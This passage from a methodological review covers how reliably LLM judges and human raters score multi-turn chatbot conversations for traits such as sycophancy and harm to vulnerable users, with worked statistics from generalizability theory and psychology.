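| Disagreement over particular transcripts | One judge excuses flattery about a poem and another does not. | Cancels if the judge is equally forgiving of every model. Otherwise it adds noise, which also shrinks with more transcripts. |
| Favouring particular models | One judge likes long replies, so a model that writes them gains in every scenario. | Can reverse the order, however many transcripts there are. |

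Raters can differ greatly in severity. In *Useless but Safe?* (2026), annotators judged whether the user's messages in a set of conversations sounded natural. The strictest called 12% of the messages natural, and the most lenient called all of them natural.

The consistency of repeated ratings depends on the trait and the judge. In *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026) had three language models repeatedly rate the same call-centre conversations on 213 measures of the callers' emotions and other states, and only 31 met the study's reliability criteria. By contrast, the judge in PRISM-X reproduced its own sycophancy scores almost perfectly.

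*Two Emojis of Difference* (Sadab and Sakhawat, 2026) gives a clear example of raters who favour particular models. Three fluent Bangla speakers rated, from 1 to 5, how well eight models had summed up 290 sentences in emojis. Each extra emoji raised one rater's mark by 0.33 points and another's by 0.09, and had no clear effect on the third's. Models that wrote more emojis therefore gained with some raters and not with others. Removing one rater changed the winning model in two of the three possible cases.

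The usual statistical test, which treats these three raters as the only ones of interest, found a significant difference between 19 of the 28 pairs of models. A test that treats the raters as a sample from a larger pool found none. Sadab and Sakhawat calculate that 27 raters would bring the generalizability coefficient to 0.80, but this number is probably too low because they treat all the variation among the models' averages as real differences. The mean square for models (11.85) is smaller than the one for the model-by-rater interaction (20.25), so the method described earlier estimates the model component as zero. More raters might instead confirm that the models are equally good.

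### The same order, different conclusions

Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, had five models act as therapists in ten-turn sessions with a simulated patient, using a benchmark called MindEval. The same five models then judged all the sessions on a scale from 1 to 5. Four of the judges put the models in exactly the same order:

| Model | Judged by Llama 3.3 70B | Judged by GPT-5.2 | Judged by Gemini 3 Flash | Judged by Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
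|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.67 | 4.05 | 4.72 | 4.84 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.51 | 3.76 | 3.95 | 3.39 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.49 | 3.63 | 3.91 | 3.31 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.29 | 3.16 | 3.00 | 2.85 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 3.38 | 2.32 | 1.69 | 1.74 |

The rank correlation between any two of these judges is 1. But if the pass mark were 3.5, four models would pass with Llama as the judge, three with GPT-5.2 or Gemini, and only one with Claude. Claude's lead over GPT-5.2 also varies from 0.16 to 1.45 points, depending on the judge. Rank correlation doesn't reflect these differences because it doesn't depend on how strictly a judge marks or how much of the scale it uses. *TherapyGym* (2026), which trained therapy chatbots, used rank correlation for that reason. The judge had to prefer the same replies as people did, but its marks didn't have to match theirs.

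Pooling transcripts from very different models also inflates agreement, as it did for the two CoMPASS judges. Suppose two judges' marks correlate at 0.4 across one model's transcripts. If the variance between the models' averages is twice the variance within a model, and both judges detect those differences equally well, the correlation across all transcripts is (2 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.8.

### Measured ceilings for single judges

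A single judge's preference for particular models limits how reliable a ranking can be (see the section on decision studies). In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Atul Anand measured this limit using about 350,000 judgments. Nine language models each scored every answer from 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) three times, on a scale from 0 to 5. The questions came from three public benchmarks of open-ended requests. Anand also built a fourth set from questions that had separated models well in a pilot, and tested a slightly different group of systems on it.

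| Question set | Ceiling with one of nine judges | Judges needed for 0.80 | Ceiling with one of six current judges | Judges needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.60 | 25 | 0.80 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.71 | 7 | 0.83 | 3 |
| Anand's own set | 0.75 | 2 | 0.93 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.79 | 2 | 0.92 | 1 |

The numbers of judges assume 30 questions, with each judge rating each answer three times. The panel of nine includes a deliberately weak judge, an outdated one and a duplicate of another judge run through a different provider, so the six current models are a better guide for choosing judges today. Even based on those six, a single judge can't reach 0.80 on MT-Bench with any number of questions, because the unrounded ceiling is 0.798. The duplicate disagreed with the original only 1–5% as much as different models disagreed with each other, so running one model several times can't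 replace a panel of different models.

The judges at first looked perfectly consistent because 99.8% of the repeated ratings were stored copies of earlier responses. Anand caught the error by noticing the repeated response IDs.

The coefficients also depend on how much the systems differ. Among ten current frontier models, differences between systems made up only 2.8% of the variance on MT-Bench, compared with 4.5% for the full group. Much of the variation between systems came from their prompts, so the nine-judge ceiling on MT-Bench fell from 0.60 to 0.40 when Anand compared the underlying models instead. All 17 published MT-Bench improvements that Anand collected were smaller than the minimum detectable difference with one judge.

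#### Changing the rubric and scale

Anand then scored MT-Bench using the benchmark's own instructions, a 1-to-10 scale, and reference answers for maths, reasoning and coding questions. With the same systems, questions and judges, the single-judge ceiling rose from 0.62 to 0.80, and the number of judges needed to reach 0.80 fell from 18 to 3. Improving the rubric therefore helped more than adding many judges would have, at almost no extra cost.

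The instructions, the scale and the reference answers all changed together, so the data can't show which helped most. If the reference answers helped most, an evaluation of sycophancy or emotional reliance would gain less from the same changes, because no one can write the correct reply to turn seven before the conversation happens. The nearest equivalent is a detailed description of what each score means.

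#### Comparing answers in pairs

A judge can read two answers and pick the better one instead of marking each separately. Anand had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline model on 24 questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders. The ceiling for one judge rose to 0.986, and was still between 0.95 and 0.97 without the oldest models. The judges barely differed in which systems they favoured, probably because judges choosing between two answers have no scale to use differently.

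A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first. The median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons was 7.0 points, so an evaluator who uses only one order could mistake this position bias for progress. The bias also varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25, so putting every system in the same position doesn't cancel it. Evaluators can correct for it by running every comparison in both orders.

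A small test can be imprecise even if it has a high ceiling. With 30 questions and one judge, the minimum detectable difference was 19 points. Pairwise comparison also can't show whether a model meets a fixed standard, since the better of two transcripts may still be harmful.

### From single answers to long dialogues

Most items in these tests are single answers, and the three replicates repeated only the judging. An evaluator needs to check at least three things before applying the counts to conversations.

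Raters may agree less about long transcripts than short ones. In *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025), the same two annotators had an average kappa of 0.76 on single-turn items about empathy and 0.64 on multi-turn ones. (A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.) The researchers suggest that the annotators had different ideas about which turn they were judging. The FIGS rubric addresses this by basing the score on the worst turn, whatever the model says later.

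Conversations also vary between runs. Most of Anand's systems gave one answer to each question, so any random variation in that answer is counted as part of the interaction between system and question. This variation is likely to be larger in a ten-turn dialogue, and reducing its effect requires more conversations rather than more judges.

The evaluator also needs to know how strongly individual judges favour particular models in long dialogues. The averages Zhu and colleagues published for MindEval allow a rough estimate. Across all five models and all five judges, the variance is about 0.50 for models, 0.13 for the judges' severity and 0.18 for the model-by-judge interaction. With one judge, reliability therefore cannot exceed 0.74, however many conversations are rated. Two judges are enough to reach 0.80 if there are many conversations.

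With only the three strongest models, the model component falls to 0.07 and the interaction to 0.13. The ceiling drops to 0.36, and reaching 0.80 takes eight judges. Both estimates are imprecise, particularly the one with three models, but they come from the same benchmark and judges. The number of judges needed therefore depends heavily on how similar the models are.

Much of the interaction among the three strongest models comes from Claude judging itself. Claude rated itself 1.45 points higher than GPT-5.2, while the other four judges rated Claude higher by an average of 0.26 points. In Anand's data, self-preference explained less than 5% of the interaction, so its importance varies. The simplest precaution is to leave the models being compared out of the judging panel.

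### Rotating the judges

Zhu and colleagues propose CyclicJudge, which requires fewer ratings than having every judge score every transcript. The judges take turns, and each conversation gets only one rating.

They divide the variance in one model's score into a scenario component σ²(s), a generation component σ²(g) for differences between conversations in the same scenario, a judge component σ²(j) and a residual σ²(e). With n scenarios, c conversations in each, and K judges drawn from a panel of P who all score every conversation, the variance of the model's average score is

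σ²(s)/n + σ²(g)/(nc) + σ²(e)/(ncK) + (σ²(j)/K) × (P − K)/(P − 1)

The last term doesn't shrink with more scenarios or conversations. It is zero only if the whole panel is used (K = P) or the judges rotate. A judge's offset is the gap between that judge's average and the panel's, so the offsets of all the judges add up to zero, and they cancel in the model's average if each judge scores the same number of conversations. Zhu and colleagues estimate the offsets separately for each target model, so each offset includes both the judge's severity and any preference for that model.

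The published components for GPT-5.2 on MindEval are 0.021 for scenarios, 0.047 for generations, 0.132 for judges and 0.207 for the residual. For an evaluation with 50 scenarios and one conversation each, they imply the following errors on the five-point scale.

| Who scores the 50 conversations | Ratings | Standard deviation of the error |
|---|---|---|
| One judge scores all of them | 50 | 0.37 |
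| A randomly chosen judge scores each one | 50 | 0.09 |
| Five judges take turns | 50 | 0.07 |
| All five judges score each one | 250 | 0.05 |

Rotating judges across scenarios removes most of the error and costs the same as using a single judge. Assigning judges at random works nearly as well, so most of the benefit comes from using several judges. The scenarios should be shuffled before the rotation starts, because otherwise one judge might get all the scenarios on one topic. The same judge should also rate every target model in a given scenario.

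In a test on MT-Bench, Zhu and colleagues allowed five ratings per scenario and checked how often the top model differed from the full panel's choice. It differed 51% of the time with a single judge, 27% when all five judges scored one conversation, and 20% when they took turns over five conversations. This comparison counts the ratings but not the cost of producing the conversations. At the earlier prices of 60 cents for a ten-turn chat and 10 cents for a rating, five chats with one rating each cost $3.50, while one chat with five ratings costs $1.10. For long dialogues, evaluators save money by keeping the number of conversations fixed and buying one rating of each instead of five, which cuts the cost per conversation from $1.10 to 70 cents.

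Rotating the judges recovers the panel's average, including any bias that all the judges share. If every judge wrongly scores fluent reassurance as good care, for example, rotation will not reveal the error, and human raters are needed to find it.

### How reliable are human raters?

Two recent studies of mental health chats show how much rater reliability can vary, even among professionals. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), three clinicians rated each of 90 conversations between chatbots and simulated users, most of whom were at some risk of suicide. After training, the clinicians used a 30-item form to rate five aspects of safety. Their agreement was 0.77 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026), 27 clinicians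 rated how concerning individual chatbot replies were, and the reliability of a single clinician's rating was only 0.31.

For sycophancy, three annotators marked ten-turn FIGS transcripts on the four-point scale. They gave exactly the same mark about half the time and were within one point of each other 92% of the time, for a weighted kappa of 0.60. (The weighted version treats near misses as partial agreement.)

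In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) had three experts answer 21 questions about conversations in which one person supported another. Their median weighted kappa was 0.58. Agreement was high on whether the supporter gave practical advice (0.77) and low on whether a reply conveyed an understanding of the other person's experiences (0.29). Raters agree more easily about behaviour visible in the text than about what someone understood or intended.

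Crowd workers tend to agree less. Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026), in *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, collected about five ratings for each of 200 conversations about films. The average of five ratings had a reliability of 0.69 for satisfaction but 0.41 for how human the recommender seemed.

If one rater has reliability r, the average of 4(1 − r)/r raters has a reliability of 0.80. The table applies this formula to the figures above. The studies used different statistics, so the results are approximate.

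| What the raters judged | Reliability of one rater | Raters per item for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|
| Response to suicide risk, trained clinicians | 0.77 | 2 |
| Sycophancy in ten-turn chats | 0.60 | 3 |
| Empathy, typical question, experts | 0.58 | 3 |
| Concerning replies, clinicians | 0.31 | 9 |
| Satisfaction, crowd workers | 0.30 | 10 |
| Humanness, crowd workers | 0.12 | 30 |

These numbers apply when the score of a single transcript or reply matters, for example when human labels are the standard for testing a judge. Estimating a model's average over hundreds of transcripts takes far fewer ratings per transcript, as long as enough different people take part.

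#### When a judge agrees with people better than people do

Researchers often report that a model judge agrees with a person more closely than two people agree with each other. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found signs of this for ratings of flattery in real conversations. In the study with 27 clinicians, a clinician's ratings correlated at 0.49 with the judge's and at 0.41 with another clinician's.

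Matching the agreement between two clinicians is a low bar for the judge. If two clinicians' ratings correlate at 0.41, a judge that reproduced their shared opinion perfectly would correlate at √0.41 = 0.64 with each clinician. The judge's observed correlation of 0.49 implies a correlation of about 0.77 with that shared opinion. The judge is a useful substitute for one noisy clinician, but it still departs from what clinicians agree on.

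The FIGS comparison has a similar problem, because the judge's kappa of 0.75 measures agreement with the median of three annotators, which is steadier than any one person's rating. A fourth annotator as good as the first three would be expected to reach about 0.70 on the same comparison. On a separate test set labelled by one person, the judge reached 0.63.

Model judges can be more consistent than people without being more accurate. On a set of news summaries, Anand found that two model judges ranked systems as reliably as three human experts. Using nine judges and 50 articles instead of one judge and 10 articles raised the reliability coefficient from 0.71 to 0.96, but rank agreement with the experts (Kendall's tau) rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. In the study of Chinese exam essays, however, Song and colleagues found the two human raters more reliable overall than the seven AI models. Combining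 human and model scores improved reliability.

### Averaging disagreement or keeping it

An average is the right summary if raters are trying to measure the same thing and differ only by mistake. But Müller and colleagues point out that low agreement on subjective qualities often reflects real differences in perception. One person may find a reply warm while another finds it intrusive, and averaging more people's ratings will produce a stable number that matches neither reaction.

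Averaging can also hide possible harm. In the suicide-risk study, the three clinicians were unanimous on 75% of the ratings and split two to one on 25%. Bentley and colleagues used the majority's rating as the standard for their judge, which agreed with it well (0.81). This is reasonable for comparing chatbots, but in a safety review it hides replies that one clinician in three considers dangerous, and those deserve a second look.

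Some researchers remove the unreliable questions instead. *TherapyGym* dropped two therapy skills on which raters' agreement was 0.35 or lower, one of which was applying cognitive behavioural techniques. The remaining scores are more reliable but omit part of what makes a good therapist.

Having raters score a few transcripts again several weeks later can show whether their disagreement reflects stable opinions or noise. If a dissenting rater gives the same mark both times, the dissent is probably a stable opinion, and the evaluator should report how many raters held it. If the mark changes, the dissent was mostly noise, and averaging is appropriate. Few studies of conversations include this step, so most can't distinguish the two.

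### Rater counts for three purposes

Five judges from different developers, taking turns, are a reasonable starting point for ranking models. With the MindEval components and many conversations, five judges give a coefficient of 0.93 for all the models but only 0.73 for the three strongest, and ranking those three would need eight judges. To decide only between two close models, pairwise comparison in both orders may need just one or two judges, but this should be piloted first because Anand tested it on single answers.

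**Applying a pass mark.** Here, severity counts as error along with favouritism. Their combined variance in the MindEval data is 0.31, so one judge's average for a model has a standard deviation of 0.56 around the average of all possible judges. To be 95% confident that a model passes, an evaluator would need it to score about 0.9 points above the mark with one judge, or 0.4 with five.

Money for more judges is better spent on having human experts mark a random sample of the same transcripts and correcting the judges' average by the difference, because adding judges can't show whether the panel's standard matches the experts'. Suppose six experts each mark the same 100 transcripts, their severity has a standard deviation of 0.3 points, and the gap between the judges' and the experts' marks has a standard deviation of 0.8 points across transcripts. The corrected score then has a standard error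 of about 0.15, and the required margin falls to roughly 0.24 points. With three experts, the margin would be about 0.31. If the rule names one frozen judge as the standard, that judge is a fixed facet and no other judges are needed, but a pass then means only that the model met that judge's standard.

False alarms can inflate the estimated rate of a rare, severe behaviour. Suppose a model encourages self-harm in 10 of 2,000 conversations, a rate of 0.5%. A judge that catches 90% of these cases and wrongly flags 1% of the other conversations will flag about 29, of which about 20 are false alarms. The apparent rate is almost three times the true one, and averaging the results of more judges with the same tendencies would not correct it.

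One sensitive judge should therefore screen everything, and three trained people should read each flagged transcript, which takes only about 90 human ratings. If each person misses 10% of real cases and wrongly confirms 5% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent, a majority vote misses about 3% of real cases and wrongly confirms less than 1% of harmless ones.

Cases that the judge misses are harder to measure. If people read 300 unflagged transcripts and find none, the rate among the rest could still be as high as 1%, which is twice the rate the evaluator is trying to estimate. Testing the judge on known severe examples that resemble the real conversations is more efficient. If it catches 60 out of 60, its miss rate is probably below 5%.

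Ordinary agreement statistics are a poor check when nearly all the cases fall into one category. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a judge and a researcher agreed about sycophancy in 18 of 19 conversations, for a kappa of 0.64. The researcher had marked all but one as sycophantic. If the judge had called every conversation sycophantic, it would also have agreed 18 times, but kappa would have been zero. For rare behaviours, it may be impossible to estimate agreement at all. In *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of companion chatbots, the researchers could do so for only 36 of their 49 categories of behaviour.

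Even with perfect raters, 10 cases in 2,000 conversations are consistent with a true rate from about 0.2% to 0.9%, and narrowing that range requires more conversations.

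## Whether a jointly produced conversation can yield a score for the model

"Model A is less sycophantic than model B" is a claim about two models, but each model wrote only its own side of the conversations used to support it. Inferring the claim from those conversations requires four assumptions: that a model has stable tendencies, that they appear whoever the model talks to and whatever the topic, that averaging over many conversations removes all other influences, and that the average predicts how the model will behave in ordinary use.

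### Stable tendencies and stable self-descriptions

Some features of a model's writing persist when its role changes. Roytburg and Ippolito (2026), in *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, built a simulated social network in which five open-weight models posted and commented under personas copied from real AI agents' accounts. They rotated the personas so that different models played each one. A simple classifier identified which model wrote a text 92% of the time, and 90% of the time for personas absent from its training data. It identified the correct persona out of 43 only 33% of the time.

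Habits of wording differ from sycophancy, however. An easy way to look for stable character traits is to give the model a personality questionnaire. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) reports that a model gives broadly the same profile each time and that different models give recognisably different ones. Such a questionnaire may be very reliable by the standards of a G-study.

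A model's self-report is a poor guide to its behaviour. In *The Personality Illusion* (2025), models' stable self-reported traits did not consistently predict what the models did in tasks. For most tasks, the associations ran in the direction expected from people 45–57% of the time, close to chance. Human trait terms might not fit language models, so a study of 25 models used a 100-item questionnaire about ways in which models themselves differ. Verbosity was the only trait on which self-reports matched behaviour. According to that study, model judges can also agree with models' self-reports where human raters do not, and adding more model judges would not reveal this.

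*Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) made self-reports as easy as possible to compare with behaviour by turning the questionnaire's own statements into short scenarios. Across 25 models and four traits, self-reports still often failed to predict which models would show more of a trait. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) found that self-reports predicted behaviour in some cases but not others. It varied the questionnaire, how the model got its identity, and whether the questions and the behavioural test shared a conversation. Prediction is easier in a shared conversation, because the model can read its own answers before it acts.

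Short scenarios and tasks differ from ten-turn dialogues, but a questionnaire that can't predict behaviour in scenarios written from its own items is unlikely to predict it better in a long conversation. It therefore can't replace the conversation.

### One safety score for every situation

A tendency can be stable and still appear in only some situations. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, David Gringras tested six models on questions about bias, truthfulness, unnecessary refusals and sycophancy, both directly and through three scaffolds, and scored 60,112 answers. The study used benchmark questions rather than conversations, but its reliability analysis is one of the few that treat safety scores as a sample from a wider range of situations.

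The analysis covers five models because the sixth had no usable sycophancy scores. The estimated generalizability coefficient for the average over all benchmarks and scaffolds is 0.251. The interaction between model and benchmark accounts for 58.8% of the random variance, and the published figures imply that stable differences between models account for only about 6%.

This coefficient is for a composite of four properties, so a low value means that a model that does well on bias does not reliably do well on truthfulness or sycophancy. Each model could still have a very consistent level of sycophancy from one user to the next, which these data don't measure. The result is therefore evidence against a single "safety" score, but much weaker evidence against a score for one trait.

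Even the sycophancy questions showed a large interaction between model and scaffold. With a scaffold that splits a question among several copies of the model, Claude Opus 4.6's rate of non-sycophantic answers fell by 16.8 percentage points, while Llama 4's rose by 18.8 points. The scaffold usually dropped the multiple-choice options from the parts it gave to the copies, so some of this difference may come from the question format.

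Five models are too few to estimate the coefficient precisely. Its 95% interval runs from 0 to 0.879, or from useless to very good. Gringras calculated the interval by resampling the five models with replacement, and only about 4% of such resamples contain all five. Even if each model's average were free of error, the true variance between models could be anywhere from about a third to eight times the estimate, and only more models would narrow that range.

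The estimate also changes with reasonable choices about the data. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy questions, 0.37 under REML with all the valid data, and zero when no data are excluded. The predicted coefficient with 12 benchmarks and eight scaffolds is 0.51, but this prediction relies on the same five models.

### The model's share depends on the other models

Four of the five models gave safe answers 67–71% of the time, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so 80.5% of the time. The variance of the five averages is about 29 squared percentage points. Without Opus it is about 2.5, far less than the error variance of about 21 implied by the published coefficient. An evaluator who had left Opus out would probably have estimated the model component, and the coefficient, as zero, even though the other four models would have given the same answers.

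Any comparison of similar models has this problem. The larger design in the earlier worked example had a coefficient of 0.84, with a variance of 0.40 between models and a relative error of 0.077. If the evaluator compares only the newest models from leading developers, and the variance between them is 0.05, the coefficient falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.077) = 0.39.

The measurement is as precise as before, with the same minimum detectable difference of 0.77 marks. Only the models are closer together.

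Roytburg and Ippolito checked how much their results depended on the choice of models. In networks with two models, an agent's own model explained 10.2% of the variance in how many comments its posts received. That share fell to 2.3% when they removed every network that included GLM-4, and rose to 25.2% when they instead removed every network that included Magistral.

A percentage of variance therefore doesn't carry over from one set of models to another. The error expressed in marks is more useful to publish because it usually carries over, as long as the new models are no more erratic than the old ones.

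### Psychology's dispute over traits and situations

Psychologists spent decades on a similar question about people. In 1929 Theodore Newcomb reported on 51 boys in 21 situations at a summer camp, using daily records of behaviour such as how much each boy talked at table. How outgoing a boy was in one situation only weakly predicted how outgoing he was in another, with an average correlation of about 0.14. Mischel (2004), in *Toward an Integrative Science of the Person*, recounts this and many similar results. Most personality psychologists saw his 1968 book on them, *Personality and Assessment*, as an attack on their field.

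The most widely accepted reply was to average over many observations. Seymour Epstein showed in 1979 that reliability rises with the number of occasions in the average, as Diener and Larsen (1984), in *Temporal Stability and Cross-Situational Consistency of Affective, Behavioral, and Cognitive Responses*, describe. Newcomb's own figure illustrates how much this can achieve. If single situations correlate at 0.14, the average over 21 situations should correlate with the average over 21 similar ones at

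21 × 0.14 / (1 + 20 × 0.14) = 0.77

The same is largely true of conversations with models. In the FIGS data on cold replies, after removing the simulated users' main effect, stable differences between the three models accounted for only about 14% of the variance in single-conversation scores. Averages over 100 conversations still gave a consistent ranking.

Mischel accepts that averages are stable but objects to what they leave out. He describes two people with the same average aggression. One is aggressive toward people he has power over and friendly toward those who have power over him, and the other does the reverse. If both patterns recur, they are facts about the two people rather than measurement error. In a study of college students, he and Philip Peake found that behaviour varied greatly between types of situation but was stable over time within each type.

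Fleeson (2004), in *Moving Personality Beyond the Person-Situation Debate*, concludes that both sides were right, because traits predict a person's behaviour poorly at a given moment but well over a long period. More recent data fit this view. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* reports that differences between people account for 48–58% of the variance in momentary personality states, so about half lies within the same person. In *How do personality traits manifest in daily life of older adults?*, differences between people accounted for only 31–55% of the variance in everyday behaviours. But for neuroticism, extraversion and openness, people's average experiences in one week correlated at 0.93 to 0.96 with their averages in another.

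Epstein's reply supports model scores less strongly than human ones. Newcomb studied 51 boys, while many model comparisons include only three to ten models, so any correlation across models is much less certain. People also meet most of their situations in ordinary life, whereas an evaluator picks the situations for a model. An average over 2,000 invented scenarios can be extremely stable even if no real group of users would produce that mix of situations.

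### An interlocutor who adapts to the model

Averaging removes influences that vary independently of the model. An interlocutor's behaviour doesn't, because each message responds to what the model has just written.

Suppose each reply's sycophancy equals a + b × (the pushiness of the user's last message), and the next message's pushiness equals c + d × (that reply's sycophancy). If bd is between −1 and 1, sycophancy settles at (a + bc) / (1 − bd) in a long conversation. If two models differ only in a, by 1 point, their scores will differ by 1 / (1 − bd) points, which is 1.43 points when b = 0.5 and d = 0.6.

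Adding more interlocutors won't remove the extra 0.43, because the same feedback happens with each of them. In practice, though, the feedback may add very little. With the turn-by-turn effects measured with people in PRISM-X, it would widen the gap by only about 1%.

If only simulated users become bolder when a model flatters them, the evaluation exaggerates the difference between the models. If real users do too, the model is partly responsible for the extra difference, and its score should include it.

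#### Actor, partner and relationship effects

In the late 1970s, David Kenny and Larry La Voie developed the *social relations model*, a method for analysing behaviour between two people. *Social Relations Modeling Information* (Kenny, 1998) explains the model's three effects with the example of trust. Sandy's *actor effect* is how much she tends to trust others, and her *partner effect* is how much others tend to trust her. Her *relationship effect* toward Mark is how much she trusts him beyond what her actor effect and his partner effect would predict.

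In a conversational evaluation, the actor effect is the target model's general tendency to show a behaviour, and the partner effect is the interlocutor's tendency to bring out that behaviour in any model. The relationship effect is the model-by-interlocutor interaction. As in a G-study, separating this interaction from noise requires repeated measurements of the same pair.

Relationship effects can be large among people. *A Dyadic IRT Model* (2019) analyzes how attractive people found each other. The rater's general leniency accounted for 44% of the variance, the rated person's general attractiveness accounted for 16%, and the remaining 40% was specific to the pair.

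Separating the effects requires each participant to meet several others. In a *round-robin* design, every member of a group of at least four interacts with every other member. Researchers who observe children's anger use this design because some children provoke more anger than others. *Links between observational measures of children's emotion and reactive versus proactive aggression* notes that an angry child on a playground may simply have met more provoking playmates.

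A *block* design splits the group in two, and each member of one half meets each member of the other. The crossed designs described earlier are block designs. Kenny (2021) points out that the method fails if each person belongs to only one pair. The same problem arises if each developer tests only its own model with its own simulated user.

In a round robin of six models, each would play the user for the other five, giving 30 pairings. Unlike a block design, it could show whether the models that flatter most as assistants also receive the most flattery when they play the user. Kenny calls such a link *generalized reciprocity*. The comparison with people is imperfect, because a model gets different instructions when it plays the user and may behave quite differently in that role.

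#### How much the partner's model explains

Roytburg and Ippolito simulated a social network that is close to a round robin, since agents running on any model could comment on any other agent's posts. In networks with two models, taking one model into account explained 10% of the variance in comments per post, and taking both into account explained 28%.

Special relationships between models explain at most part of that increase. Some models may comment more on everyone's posts, which is a general effect of the commenter. Each pair of models also had only about ten networks, so chance differences between networks could account for a few percentage points.

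The published grid of who commented on whom helps to separate these effects. For each pair of models, it gives the number of comments relative to the number expected under random mixing. For two-model networks, the analysis of variance described earlier attributes about two-thirds of the variance in the grid to the model that wrote the post and just under a fifth to the model that commented. Only about 15% is left for pair-specific effects and noise. Agents running on gpt-oss-20b, for example, received more comments than expected from all five models, including their own.

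So who the partner is matters a great deal in this network, but a given partner mostly affects everyone in the same way. That is encouraging for averaging scores over interlocutors, although popularity on a social network may work differently from sycophancy in a private conversation.

Models may also adapt less to particular partners than people do. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) compared real pairs in a communication game with artificial pairs of players who had not talked to each other. Real human pairs gradually came to share more wording, from about 10% of turns to more than 30% by round 30, while artificial human pairs stayed near zero. Model pairs shared wording in 95–100% of turns whether the pair was real or artificial. That left almost no room for an increase, so the test could have missed some adaptation. If models do adapt less to particular partners, that is another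 reason simulated users may understate the model-by-interlocutor interaction.

### Live and replayed conversations

An evaluator can stop the user from adapting to each model by recording the user's messages once and replaying them to every model. The user then adds no variation between runs, but the recorded messages may not fit a new model's replies.

If an evaluation replays the entire history, including another model's replies, and the target model writes only the next turn, the conversation up to that point makes sense. But the target may have to respond to a situation it would never have got into.

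Suppose a user reveals a plan to stop taking medication only after the model has been encouraging for several turns. In live conversations with model A, users reveal the plan 40% of the time, and the model approves it in 25% of those conversations, so it fails in 10% of all conversations. With model B, users reveal the plan 5% of the time, and the model approves it in 60% of those conversations, so it fails in 3% of all conversations.

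A fails less often than B in a replay that starts with the user's plan (25% compared with 60%), but more often in live conversations (10% compared with 3%). The live result is the one to use for choosing between the models, because it also reflects how often conversations with each model reach the point where the user has a plan. The replay is more useful to B's developer, because it shows that B handles that point badly.

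Replayed histories can also be unfair to the target model because they often come from conversations in which an earlier model went wrong. The target inherits replies that it might not have written, and if it tends to stay consistent with them, it will look worse than it would in its own conversations.

In a combined design, the evaluator stops each model's live conversations at turn five and has every model continue each of them. With three models, this gives nine combinations of which model produced the first half and which produced the second. The evaluator can then compare results by first-half model to see how much the early turns matter, and by second-half model to see how well each one deals with the same situation.

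### Equal averages and unequal harm

An interaction between model and interlocutor is error if the evaluator wants to know how models compare on average and the pattern would change with another sample of users. It is a finding if the pattern recurs with new users of the same recognisable type and would affect a decision. For example, a developer might decide not to release a model that does badly with people in a mental health crisis, but knowing that it does badly with "simulated user 3" is of little use.

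Suppose 10% of conversations involve vulnerable users, and two models cause harm at these rates:

| Model | Other users (90%) | Vulnerable users (10%) | All conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| D | 0.5% | 15.5% | 2% |

C and D have identical averages, so in a G-study with this mix of users, the true model component would be zero and the entire difference would count as interaction. But a vulnerable user is almost eight times as likely to be harmed in a conversation with D as in one with C. Over 20 independent conversations, that user's chance of being harmed at least once is 33% with C and 97% with D.

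The average also depends on who the users are. If only 1% of conversations involved vulnerable users, D's overall rate would fall to 0.65%, and D would look much safer than C. If half of them did, as might happen on a crisis-support service, D's rate would be 8%. C's rate would be 2% in both cases. An average predicts harm in use only for a population with a similar mix of users, and automated audits rarely try to reproduce the mix of users in a real population.

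A profile that gives a separate rate for each group avoids this problem, because readers can apply their own weights. Gringras similarly recommends reporting scaffold results separately for each model and benchmark. A profile is most useful when the groups differ in ways a developer can identify before release, such as language, age or signs of distress.

The evaluator needs enough conversations from each group to estimate its rate. In a proportional sample of 500, only 50 would involve vulnerable users, and the 95% margin of error around D's rate of 15.5% would be about ±10 percentage points. With 250 conversations from each group, the margin would be about ±4.5 points. The evaluator could still calculate the overall average by weighting vulnerable users at 10% and other users at 90%.

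If the decision depends on protecting the people most at risk, the figure to compare with the limit is the failure rate in the worst-affected group. But the highest of several noisy rates tends to be too high. If a model fails in 10% of conversations with each of ten types of user, and the evaluator runs 50 conversations per type, the highest observed rate will be about 17% on average. Evaluators can avoid this bias by naming the group of concern before testing. If they don't know which group to name, they can use half of the conversations to find the worst-affected group and the other half to estimate its rate.
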